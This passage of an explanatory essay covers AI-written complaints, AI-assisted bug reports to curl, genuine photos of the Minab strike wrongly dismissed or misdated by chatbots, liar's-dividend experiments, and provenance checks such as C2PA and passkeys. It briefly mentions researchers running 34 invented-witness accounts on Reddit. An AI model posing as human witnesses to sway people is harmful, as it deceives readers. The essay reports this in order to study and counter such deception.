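Ombudsmen, councils and courts describe rising numbers of complaints and often blame AI. The widest survey, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), examined 2,288 government services in 12 countries, using language models to search and people to check the results. It found 84 cases in 11 countries where demand had surged and an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI. Officials had blamed AI in 58 of them. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones.

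Schmitz and colleagues say their method can't show that AI caused any of these surges. Only some of the surges they charted began around the release of ChatGPT. In nearly all the cases, real claimants used a model to write the text and then submitted it themselves.

British and Irish bodies have had similar experiences:

- Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, reports that complaints to the Property Ombudsman in the first half of 2026 were more than 50% above the same period in 2024. AI drafting is one of the causes given, along with housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights.
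- Social services in Rhondda Cynon Taf, in Wales, noticed more complaints that were probably written with AI, according to Lewis (2026), in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*.
- Ireland's Data Protection Commission responded to a surge by asking people to send "something short and to the point", as Brennan (2026) reports in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*.
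- The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles disputes with British banks and insurers, says that AI-generated complaints often cite laws and rulings that don't exist and are increasingly causing delays (Lipson, in *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*).

For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum used freedom of information requests to get three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies. The figures rose overall, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's part in the rise, and he calls the evidence that AI contributed circumstantial and anecdotal.

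These officials complain about length, volume and invented law, but they don't say the complainants are fake. A bank may have charged a customer twice even if she cites a ruling that a chatbot invented, and the ombudsman can tell from her statements. The invented ruling wastes time and deserves the rebuke it gets, but it is very weak evidence about whether the bank charged her twice.

Large numbers of complaints are also harder to interpret now. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) warns against using volume to measure how strongly people feel, because AI makes volume a worse signal. The same problem affects corroboration. Forty separate letters about one care home used to be strong evidence, partly because forty people had taken the trouble to write, but an official now has to check that the letters come from forty different people.

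### People who could not have written a formal complaint

More complaints can also mean that more wronged people are complaining. Schmitz and colleagues list the burdens of dealing with the state: learning the rules, filling in forms, gathering documents and repeatedly explaining the case to new people. Some governments tolerate these burdens or deliberately keep them because they reduce demand. Demand rises when the burden falls, even without AI. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%, an increase that can be explained without assuming that residents were making up problems.

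Chatbots reduce several of these burdens. JUSTICE, a British legal think tank, and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people for *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, 16% (about 230 people) had asked a chatbot for help, according to the Law Gazette. One of them pasted an email from their own lawyer into a chatbot because they couldn't follow the jargon.

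Rosenbaum cites an American study in which 18% of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a government agency, showed signs of AI-generated text. He adds that the American experience suggests AI may be particularly useful to people less proficient in English. Officials who are quicker to dismiss complaints that sound like a chatbot will therefore tend to dismiss the people who most needed help writing them.

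Ombudsmen could test whether AI-drafted complaints are worse by comparing the share of them they uphold with the share of other complaints they uphold. Rosenbaum's figures are only totals, so they don't answer that question. A software project has published something close to an answer for its own tip line.

### The curl project

curl is a free program that moves data across the internet, and it runs inside billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish developer, leads a small team of maintainers. Outsiders who find a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit, report it to the team through a website called HackerOne. From April 2019 the project paid rewards for valid reports, an arrangement known as a bug bounty.

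*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's seven-member security team handled vulnerability reports. On average, someone replied within the first hour. The team then assessed the claim and quickly dismissed most reports. If one seemed to have merit, they asked the reporter follow-up questions, ran any code supplied and discussed the problem with the reporter. Only a small fraction of reports proved to be real vulnerabilities.

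Machine-written junk nearly broke this system in 2025. Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He required reporters to say whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Offenders he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the rewards would stop on 31 January 2026, to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting".

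The failure of the declaration rule is consistent with experiments in which people who admitted to using AI were trusted less. If honest answers are penalised, people soon stop giving them. Bans work better when people must give their real names to be paid. The SEC, which has to identify people before paying them, barred five from its programme in its 2025 fiscal year over repeated frivolous claims.

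The junk then almost disappeared. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports had been arriving since March at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Nearly all the reports used AI.

| Period | Reports reaching curl |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week |
| May 2026 | more than one a day |
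| July 2026 | intake closed |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 |
| Late October 2026 | about 10 a day |

Stenberg told etn.se, a Swedish trade publication, that the reports improved mainly because the tools got better, though ending the bounty may also have driven away people who wanted easy money. He said countless other projects had seen the same change, and when he asked on social media, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed it. The poll was informal, as he acknowledged, but curl's decision to end its own bounty probably doesn't explain why Firefox received better reports.

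Good reports were exhausting too. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. In July, the team accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, and he ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he said it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. In his weekly email of 8 August, he reported that the backlog he had feared had not arrived.

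The pressure had returned by October. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October people should report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, where anyone could help assess them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity.

When people told Stenberg to ignore the "AI slop", he answered in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds of reports from the past few months had involved AI to some extent, and that refusing to fix a real flaw because AI had found it would leave users exposed. About 15% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, and about 43% of reports earlier in the year described ordinary bugs. Discarding 100 typical reports would have avoided about 42 useless ones but lost about 58 that described real problems, though many were minor.

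In November, Anthropic sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an automated scanning program that curl had asked to join (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports identified a real problem. Three others were not bugs at all, and following the advice in the last one would have created the flaw it warned about. By then the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

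In 2025, machine wording was a useful warning sign at curl because so much of the AI-written material was junk. By the autumn of 2026 every report had it, so it no longer helped the maintainers judge them. A rule against AI text adopted for good reasons in January would have shut out every reporter by October.

curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks people to explain problems briefly in their "own human voice" and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. It promises that a human will acknowledge each report and that the team will explain any rejection. Reporters may use AI to find a flaw but have to spend a few minutes making the message readable. The Irish data protection commissioners' request for short complaints is similar, and an honest person can meet either one, though brevity in a second language takes more work.

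The parallel with whistleblowing is limited. A maintainer can run the code and see the flaw without trusting the reporter, but the nurse's regulator has to rely on her word at least long enough to send for the rota. curl could also make most of its reports public, but publishing a whistleblower's report would identify her to her employer and publicize unproven charges against the people she accuses. And a project run largely by volunteers can close its tip line for July, while a hospital regulator that did so would leave patients on understaffed wards for a month.

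### Why a wrongly dismissed tip is hard to find

If an official at a regulator rejected a true tip because they thought AI had made it up, they might record only "insufficient information", and the whistleblower might never learn that her writing was the reason. If she had reported anonymously, she could not complain in public without revealing her identity. If the wrongdoing never came to light another way, nobody else would learn that her tip was true, and the case would not appear in ACFE's figures, which include only detected frauds.

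Ignored tips usually come to light after a disaster. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about the financier Bernard Madoff's business over 16 years and still failed to uncover his fraud. The public learned about those complaints because the scheme collapsed and investigators went back through the files. A true tip dismissed as machine-written would probably stay hidden in the same way, and chatbots have been common for only about four years, so there has been little time for such cases to surface.

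Regulators could test these suspicions before a collapse. They could have officials note when they suspect that a machine wrote a tip, then fully investigate a random sample of the tips they closed at first reading. If the suspected tips proved true about as often as the others, officials would know that the suspicion was making them miss real reports. If almost none proved true, they would have good reason to read such tips last.

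## Real photographs and recordings dismissed as AI

A photograph or recording seems to need less investigation than a tip to a regulator, because anyone can see or hear what it contains without knowing who made it. That advantage has shrunk now that a one-sentence prompt can generate a convincing scene. People who dislike what a genuine picture shows, sometimes including the people in it, can say that AI made it.

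### The graves in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli attacks on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in the south of the country. Iranian authorities said that 168 people had died, according to Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. *Fact check* (2026), from the German public broadcaster DW, cites a UN report that put the number at around 150. Iran blamed the United States and Israel, and Israel reportedly denied responsibility. In March, outsiders could not yet settle who had killed the children, and pictures from Minab were evidence in that dispute. In November, Newsweek described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, among other failures.

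A photograph of the graves dug for the victims spread widely. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, an entry based on a Guardian report, describes neat rows of 20 graves, with more than 60 finished, rectangles chalked out for dozens more, and a few clusters of people standing around them. Google's Gemini and X's chatbot Grok both misidentified the photograph as showing another disaster, in Turkey or Indonesia.

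Researchers confirmed the location from satellite images and other visual evidence. The usual method is to find fixed features in a photograph, such as a road, a wall or a line of trees, and look for the same arrangement from above. Satellite images taken on different days can also show when digging began. Dozens of graves in rows of 20 make an unusually clear pattern. The method can establish where and roughly when a photograph was taken, but not who is buried in the graves or who fired the missile.

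### An old picture or an artificial one

Neither chatbot described the photograph as AI-generated. A photograph of graves in Turkey would be genuine but falsely captioned. But the public question was whether the picture was real, and the Guardian's headline was "Why did AI say it wasn't real?" A picture can be "not real" because a machine generated it or because someone reused it from another disaster. Readers who hear either explanation will probably disregard the picture.

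The two claims call for different checks. AI-detection software could at best show that the picture came from a camera, not that it was taken in Minab rather than Turkey. The claim that a picture is old is easier to test, because copies of a published picture usually remain online. Anyone who says that a photograph dates from an earlier disaster should be able to find an earlier copy with a reverse image search. The satellite comparison dealt with both claims because it matched the picture to a particular cemetery in Minab, and an image generator is very unlikely to produce such a match.

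Grok made the same kind of mistake about other pictures. A post on X claimed that a video of crowds outside the wrecked Minab school showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, and Grok also linked the video to that attack. DW found that the video was genuine and that footage from Peshawar looks entirely different. AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* covers two photographs of an emaciated child that US senator Bernie Sanders posted. A journalist took them in Gaza in July 2025, but Grok dated them to 2016, and people then repeated on social media that the child was in Yemen.

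Rows of fresh graves look much alike everywhere. A chatbot has probably learned from many captioned pictures of past disasters and from none of last week's. If it answers with the event that a picture most resembles, it will tend to mistake new atrocities for older ones. This is a guess about the cause, but it fits all three mistakes.

Three mistakes don't give an error rate, because nobody counted the pictures that the chatbots placed correctly. Gemini was right about the fake employee badge in the food-delivery hoax, but there it could read a watermark and didn't have to work out where a photo was taken. A wrong answer from Grok can do more damage than a wrong score from a detector, because users can ask Grok publicly, under the post they doubt, and the reply names a place and a year. The answer sounds researched, so the person who asked may believe they have checked the picture.

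### Fakes of the same strike

Readers who doubted pictures from Minab had seen fake ones. One image, shared widely, including by the British MP Zarah Sultana, showed people leaning over children's bodies at what seemed to be the funeral. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, told Full Fact that AI had generated it. Several shrouds carried identical portraits, some faces in the middle distance were featureless smears, and the number of portraits on each body grew towards the back of the scene. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact could find said it had shared the AI image "symbolically", to convey the scale of the tragedy.

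In *Fact check* (2026), the Pakistani newspaper Dawn examined a funeral image, possibly the same one, and noticed that the photo frames beside two of the bodies were identical. A reverse image search found no credible outlet that had used the image.

Other false claims relied on real pictures. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Bombing of an Iranian School*, supporters of Iran's former monarchy said that a failed Iranian rocket had hit the school, and posted an image of the supposed launch. The picture came from Zanjan, roughly 800 miles away, and showed snow-capped mountains that can't be seen from Minab. Checking the location showed that the claim about this picture was false, just as it had confirmed that the photograph of the graves was genuine. An AI detector would not have helped, because the launch picture was a real photograph.

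The fakes were not confined to Minab or to anonymous accounts. In EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, says that by 4 March the war might already have set a record for viral AI-generated videos and images in a conflict. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, report that AI-generated pictures from an agency called SalamPix fooled international newsrooms, including their own at DW. By October, AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checked, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026). Full Fact checks claims that already look doubtful, so the figure doesn't show how common AI fakes are among news pictures in general, but it does make it reasonable to ask whether a shocking image is AI-generated.

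It is sensible to ask whether a picture is fake, but when it shows ground that can be checked, a reader who dismisses it because fakes are common ignores the most useful evidence in it. The photograph of the graves showed a wide stretch of ground, which gave researchers something to match. The fake funeral image was a close view of grief with no identifiable landmark, and its maker had no reason to include one. Many genuine pictures are close-ups too, including the photographs of the child in Gaza, which offered little to match from above.

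### A man in the road and a bag from a window

In late December 2025, during protests in Tehran, somebody filmed a man sitting alone in the road in front of security forces on motorcycles. Many people compared him to the man who stood in front of tanks near Beijing's Tiananmen Square in 1989. Supporters of the Iranian government dismissed the video as AI-generated, though it was authentic.

The accusation suits a government with that kind of problem because the video is hard to verify. It is short, nobody in it gives a name, and the people best placed to confirm it would risk arrest by coming forward. The accusation is also easy to make plausible. People often sharpen blurry phone footage with AI tools before sharing it, and a sharpened still would show real signs of machine editing. As with the nurse's tidied grammar, an accuser could correctly detect the editing and still be wrong about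 whether the man was there.

Around the start of September 2025, a video circulated of someone dropping a dark bag from an upper window of the White House. The president's press staff indicated to journalists that it was genuine and showed a contractor doing routine maintenance. On 2 September, Donald Trump told reporters that the video was probably AI-generated and that the windows were sealed. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

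Trump called the video AI after his own staff had treated it as real, and nothing about the recording had changed in between. He may not have known what his staff had said. Hardly anybody needed to know what was in the bag, and the remark about blaming AI was at least partly a joke. Still, the episode is informative because a president can easily guess that a video is AI, and the guess reaches far more people than the correction.

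A leader's claim that images are AI-generated is sometimes too vague to test. On 21 October 2026, four days after serious riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter that cites the news agency AFP, notes that he did not say which images he meant. Some were probably fake, as in most such events. But an accusation that names no particular picture also casts doubt on the genuine ones, and the people who recorded those have no specific claim to rebut.

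### The liar's dividend

The term "liar's dividend" comes from a 2019 article by the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron on deepfakes, which are recordings of real people fabricated with AI. They argued that a false denial of a genuine recording becomes more believable as the public learns how good fakes have become. Warning people about deepfakes may therefore also help liars.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a calculation. Suppose that a platform runs recordings through a detector before showing them. If b, d and f again stand for the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate, the probability that a recording which passes the detector is nonetheless fake is

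b × (1 − d) ÷ [b × (1 − d) + (1 − b) × (1 − f)]

This is the amount of doubt that a guilty politician can exploit. With a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine recordings, it works out as follows:

| Share of such recordings that are fake | Doubt without a detector | Doubt after the recording passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 29% |

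The audience has to guess the figure in the first column, and a politician can try to raise that guess by saying that anything can be forged now. Cameras that cryptographically sign their recordings would remove the liar's dividend for signed recordings but increase it for unsigned ones.

A politician's denial should be treated as almost no evidence, like the delivery companies' denials after the Reddit hoax, because guilty and innocent politicians would both issue one. A lying politician benefits only if voters overestimate how common fakes are or trust the denial more than they should.

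### Testing the dividend on voters

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals fake. Its five online studies ran between February 2021 and November 2022, with 15,287 American adults in all. Each participant learned of one of four scandals, two involving Democrats and two involving Republicans, in which a former politician had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In every study some participants read a transcript of the remark, and in two studies others watched the video.

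In four of the studies, some participants then saw no reply from the politician, while others read an invented statement in which the politician called the story false. One version of the statement stressed that people can no longer know what to believe, a strategy Schiff and colleagues call informational uncertainty. The other blamed the politician's opponents, which they call oppositional rallying. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The team combined the four answers into one score and measured changes in standard deviations.

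| Politician's claim | Scandal in text, February 2021 | Scandal in text, November 2022 | Scandal on video, February 2021 | Scandal on video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| My opponents are behind this | +0.15 | +0.21 | no clear gain | +0.14 |

Across the four studies, the average gain for scandals reported in text was 0.17 for the first claim and 0.21 for the second. In the first study, about 44% of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either claim, a large difference for a single short statement.

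Schiff and colleagues had expected the appeal against opponents to work mainly on the politician's own side. It raised support by 0.28 among people of the same party, but also by 0.17 among people of the other party. Neither claim reduced general trust in the news media, though trust was already low. In the groups that saw no reply, between 23% and 33% said they trusted the media.

The gain in support did not clearly depend on people believing the lie. Three of the studies found no significant change in whether people believed the story. In the last study, Schiff and colleagues asked more directly whether the politician had really made the remark. Of those who saw no reply, 44% thought so, compared with 36% and 35% of those who read the two claims. Some people who read the claims may have accepted that the remark was real and liked the politician better for fighting back.

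The remaining study compared three active replies to a scandal reported in text. Claiming misinformation gained the politician 0.10 more than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. The dividend may therefore not depend on the current spread of fakes, since politicians have always been able to say "I never said that." Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that fakes may also have made plain denials more believable, which their experiment could not test.

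These results are limited evidence about accusations of machine authorship, because the politician in the text versions called the story false and misleading but never said that a chatbot had written it. The politician said that AI had fabricated the evidence only in the video versions, where the claim mostly failed. The well-known finding of a liar's dividend for text therefore concerns claims of "fake news".

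Other features could make the real effect larger or smaller. The politicians had left office, the scandals were embarrassing remarks rather than crimes, and participants read the denial seconds after the accusation. In real life the two may be days apart, with other people commenting in between. Schiff and colleagues also tested a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim. In that study the gain was only 0.08 without the fact-check and almost nothing with it.

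### Does it work on video now?

The last of these experiments ended in November 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. Familiarity with deepfakes was already growing, as the share of participants who had never heard of software that fabricates video fell from 22% in the first study to 8% in the fourth. Schiff and colleagues thought this might help explain why one claim about video succeeded in 2022 after failing in 2021, though they noted that the later study took place just after an election.

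At the beginning of 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). They asked participants to imagine finding it on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read a statement in which the politician called the video a deepfake, and the other half read an apology.

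Participants rated the politicians' leadership higher after the deepfake claim than after the apology. On a scale from 1 to 7, one politician scored 4.39 after the claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other scored 4.07 and 3.01. Participants who had read the claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

Grohmann and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that people can be persuaded to doubt a genuine video, but much weaker evidence of how much a politician gains from that doubt. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, so part of the gap between the two groups reflects the harm done by confessing. Their own analysis supports this reading, since doubt about the video accounted for 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap, or about a sixth. They also had no group that saw the video without a reply from the politician, which was the comparison Schiff and colleagues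 used for video.

The participants also knew nothing about these politicians and could not vote for them, which removed party loyalty from the experiment and may have made the claim easier to accept. Grohmann and colleagues suggest that the earlier American studies had the opposite problem. Half of their videos were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to find familiar material more credible. An experiment with recent, realistic fakes, genuine clips and a group that saw no reply would show whether video still gives the protection it once did.

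### What happened when politicians tried it

Denials of real photographs and recordings have had mixed results. In 2017 Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photographs. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. Neither man needed AI to make his claim. Schiff and colleagues mention both men and describe a more serious case in Gabon, where an allegation that a video of the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup.

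The closest study of public reaction comes from Sudan. In July 2023, three months into the country's civil war, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him and two other men was AI-generated. Evidence later showed that it was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust of his claim and 1.9% expressed acceptance.

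Mohamed compared this with a recording that was fake. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted audio in which the head of Sudan's army seemed to order an attack on civilians, and investigators later found that AI had generated it. Commenters mostly rejected that too, with 82.1% distrusting the post and 9.4% believing it. They were right both times, but rarely because they could hear the difference. Only about one in ten of their reasons for rejecting the fake was that AI had made it, and more than a third were objections to the person who posted it. Some commenters thought the recording was genuine and argued the orders in it were justified.

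More people engaged with the recording in Ardol's case. About 35% of the reasons for rejecting his denial were arguments that AI had not made the recording. One commenter pointed out that the voices overlapped in a way AI could not produce at the time. That reasoning was sound in 2023 but would be risky now. Many others simply said they had known for years what sort of man he was.

The most-liked comments under a politician's post are not a sample of public opinion, and Mohamed warns against inferring beliefs from them. Still, they suggest a limit on the liar's dividend that the experiments could not detect. A denial relies on the speaker's existing credibility, and Ardol had very little with the people who replied to him. The participants in Germany had never heard of the politicians in their experiment, so they had no such reason to be sceptical. A denial by a trusted minister or a respected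 hospital might be more effective than Ardol's or those in the German experiment, which is worrying because it would also be the hardest to overturn.

### How recordings keep people honest

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini described what is at stake before image generators were widely available. Like Herbert, Rini starts from the idea that people can trust strangers partly because speakers fear for their reputation. Rini argues that recordings strengthen that fear in two ways.

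The first is what she calls acute correction, in which a recording shows that someone's account was false. Richard Nixon denied knowing of the Watergate cover-up for months, until a tape from his own office proved otherwise, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter who had recorded him. He said he could not recognise the voice because he only ever heard his own through his body. The public was unconvinced and he soon resigned.

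The second, which Rini thinks matters more, is passive regulation. People who know that an event may have been recorded have a reason to describe it truthfully, even if nobody ever plays a recording. She limits this mainly to public events, since few people expect to be recorded at home. The nurse's hospital falls in between. Phones are common on wards, but filming patients is usually forbidden, so managers who deny that the ward was understaffed have less to fear from a video than a politician at a rally does.

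Rini's paper also discusses Trump's 2017 warning on Twitter, after he dismissed James Comey as director of the FBI, that Comey had better hope there were no "tapes" of their conversations. The threat made sense only because everyone took tapes to be decisive. When none appeared, many observers concluded that Comey was telling the truth. Eight years later, Trump suggested that a video his staff had treated as real was probably AI.

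Rini fears that deepfakes will remove the check that recordings provide on testimony. People watching a video seem to see the event for themselves, without having to trust whoever held the camera. Once the video might be a fabrication, they must either trust its source or estimate the odds that it is fake. The recording then becomes another piece of testimony and can no longer serve as an independent check. Liars would have less reason to worry, because honest people would lose the best means of proving them wrong.

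The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023) that people who trust pictures have always relied on other people. He draws on Dominic Lopes, who observes that digital cameras made manipulation easy without destroying confidence in news photographs, because news organisations treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. Similarly, someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed and maintained it, even though no particular person has told them the temperature.

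On this view, fakes are an old problem of enforcement. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* challenges Rini's argument with faked press photographs from the 1920s and 1930s, when readers had to judge a picture partly by which newspaper had printed it. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, also disputes the claim that recordings are the unique backstop for testimony. Habgood-Coote adds that different witnesses can check one another, so society would not collapse if a video became just one more witness. But he accepts that deceptive fakes lower the standing of genuine videos, and that there are good reasons to be pessimistic about how people make and share images.

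The Minab photograph largely supports this reply. Comparison with other evidence vindicated it, and someone could have checked a written description of the cemetery in much the same way. The Sudanese comments also fit, since many people judged the recordings by who had posted them. But SalamPix shows how professional trust can fail. Newsrooms accepted its pictures because they came from an agency, the kind of source readers are supposed to be able to rely on. Enforcement eventually worked, but only after the images had gone out.

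Rini's argument is stronger for pictures that no institution vouches for. Whoever filmed the man in the Tehran road could not safely sign the video, so viewers who judge pictures by their source could rely only on the reputation of the account that shared it. In 1974 it did not matter that the Watergate tape came from a man half the country distrusted, because people could hear it for themselves. A protester's video also needs to be credible whatever its source, and viewers can establish some of that credibility by checking the street, the weather and other people's footage of the same evening, without knowing who filmed it.

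## Ways to check a witness without judging the prose

Strangers could check the Tehran video against the street it showed, but a lot of wrongdoing happens where outsiders can't look. Imagine a ministry clerk who handles invoices for building contracts and notices that one company pays the deputy minister's brother a "consultancy fee" shortly before winning each contract. He posts this on a public forum under a made-up name, and the first person to reply says ChatGPT wrote it. He could answer with his drafts, a signed photograph, proof that a person runs the account, or the word of someone who knows him. None of these depends on his style, but most could help the ministry find him.

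### Drafts and version histories

The fiction writers accused in 2026 relied on records of their writing process, and photographers can use similar evidence. If a picture is judged to be probably AI-generated, LCE Group's *AI Policy v1* (2026), the rules of a photography competition, lets the entrant appeal by sending the original capture files or documents showing how they worked. The policy also acknowledges that "absolute certainty cannot always be achieved".

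A record of how a text was written is better evidence if someone other than the writer keeps it. A Word document is a compressed folder of small text files, one of which stores the total editing time in minutes. Anyone can open the folder and change that number or the dates stored with it. Git, the most widely used version-control program, takes its dates from the writer's own computer, so a short script can fake a year of history in an afternoon. Google keeps the version history of a Google Docs file on its own servers, where the writer can't backdate it. But a cheat can still retype a chatbot's text into the file, and some browser add-ons will do the typing automatically. A chatbot can also write rough "early drafts" of a finished text.

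The clerk wrote his post on his phone in twenty minutes. His drafts could show that he typed it, but not that the bribes took place. His notebook would be far more useful, because he copied down invoice numbers and dates as he saw them, and an auditor could compare these with the ministry's accounts.

A witness can have his notes dated without showing them to anyone at the time. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and in practice nobody can find a different file that gives the same string. If he photographs his notebook each month and has a time-stamping service sign the hash of the picture with the date, anyone he later shows the picture to can recompute the hash and confirm that the picture existed by then. If that date is earlier than the first newspaper report about the company he describes, he didn't make up the story after reading the report, though he could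 have made it up before.

Publishing the record itself is dangerous for the witness, because Word usually saves the name of the account that created a file, and colleagues may recognize his handwriting.

### Signed photographs and recordings

Suppose the clerk photographs one of the invoices instead. The main standard for proving where a picture came from is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. It works like this:

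1. A camera or phone holds a secret signing key and a certificate that vouches for the key. When the photographer presses the shutter, the device computes a hash of the image.
2. The device writes a statement called a manifest, which contains the hash and details such as the device model, the time and sometimes the place. It signs the manifest with the secret key and attaches it to the file.
3. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program records the changes and signs a new manifest that refers back to the old one.
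4. The viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signatures. If anyone has altered the image without recording it, the hashes don't match.

A valid manifest shows which device or program signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the caption is true, and a camera will sign a photograph of a screen displaying a fake. Signing devices also have bugs. In 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III could sign an image as a genuine photograph even though the camera had not captured it, and Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked its certificates.

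Leica sold the first camera with C2PA signing in 2023, and Sony and Nikon added it to some professional models. In 2025 Google built it into the Pixel 10, whose camera app signs every photo. Older and cheaper phones mostly don't sign photos or video, so the people most likely to film a crackdown are among the least likely to have a signed recording.

Manifests also get lost between the camera and the viewer. Social networks usually compress uploads and discard the attached data, and screenshots don't copy it. The manifests that OpenAI and other companies attach to generated images to mark them as artificial get lost in the same way. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video carrying C2PA data to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. A California law passed that month bars large platforms from knowingly stripping such data starting in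 January 2027. The standard also allows for an invisible watermark that survives compression and lets software look up the missing manifest online. Until such fixes are common, a missing manifest is no reason to suspect a picture.

A signed photograph of the invoice doesn't prove the invoice is genuine, because the clerk could have printed a forgery and photographed that. The deputy minister may also learn from it that the picture was taken on a Pixel 10 at 18:40 on a Tuesday, which might narrow the search to a handful of people when checked against the building's door log. Google gives each Pixel photo its own signing key so that nobody can link two photos to the same phone, but this doesn't hide the time. A platform that strips the data protects the clerk but also removes his proof. He would do better to keep the signed original and show it only to someone he trusts.

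### Proof that an account has a person behind it

Reddit began a scheme of this kind in March 2026. According to TechYes' *Reddit human verification bots crackdown* (2026), developers can register automated accounts, which then carry an "[APP]" label. If an unlabelled account behaves suspiciously, Reddit may ask whoever runs it to confirm that they are human. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, says such requests will be rare.

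The least intrusive check is a passkey. The user's phone creates a pair of matching keys and gives the site the public one. To check the user, the site sends a random number, which the phone signs with the private key once the user gives a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The fingerprint never leaves the phone. Other options are World ID, which scans people's irises, and government identity documents. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots* reports that local age-verification laws may force Reddit to use documents in Britain, Australia and some American states, though the company would prefer not to.

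None of these checks depends on the wording. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit has no plans for now to act against AI-generated text that real people post. Huffman finds such text annoying but expects people to keep writing that way. In an interview quoted by Biometric Update, he said the point was whether a human was using Reddit, "regardless of the tooling you're using". This is a sensible standard, and it would clear the nurse who had a chatbot tidy her grammar.

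Most of the invented witnesses would pass a passkey check. The Zurich researchers said they had reviewed every comment from their 34 accounts, so a person was available to touch a fingerprint reader whenever Reddit asked. The man behind the food-delivery hoax would have passed too. A passkey shows at most that someone is holding an unlocked device, and one person can hold passkeys for 34 accounts.

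Personhood credentials are designed to close that gap. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues described them in 2024. An issuer, such as a government or a company with iris scanners, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't yet have a credential, then puts one on their phone. The credential contains a secret number, s. When the person joins a site called v, the phone computes a pseudonym:

pseudonym = H(s, v)

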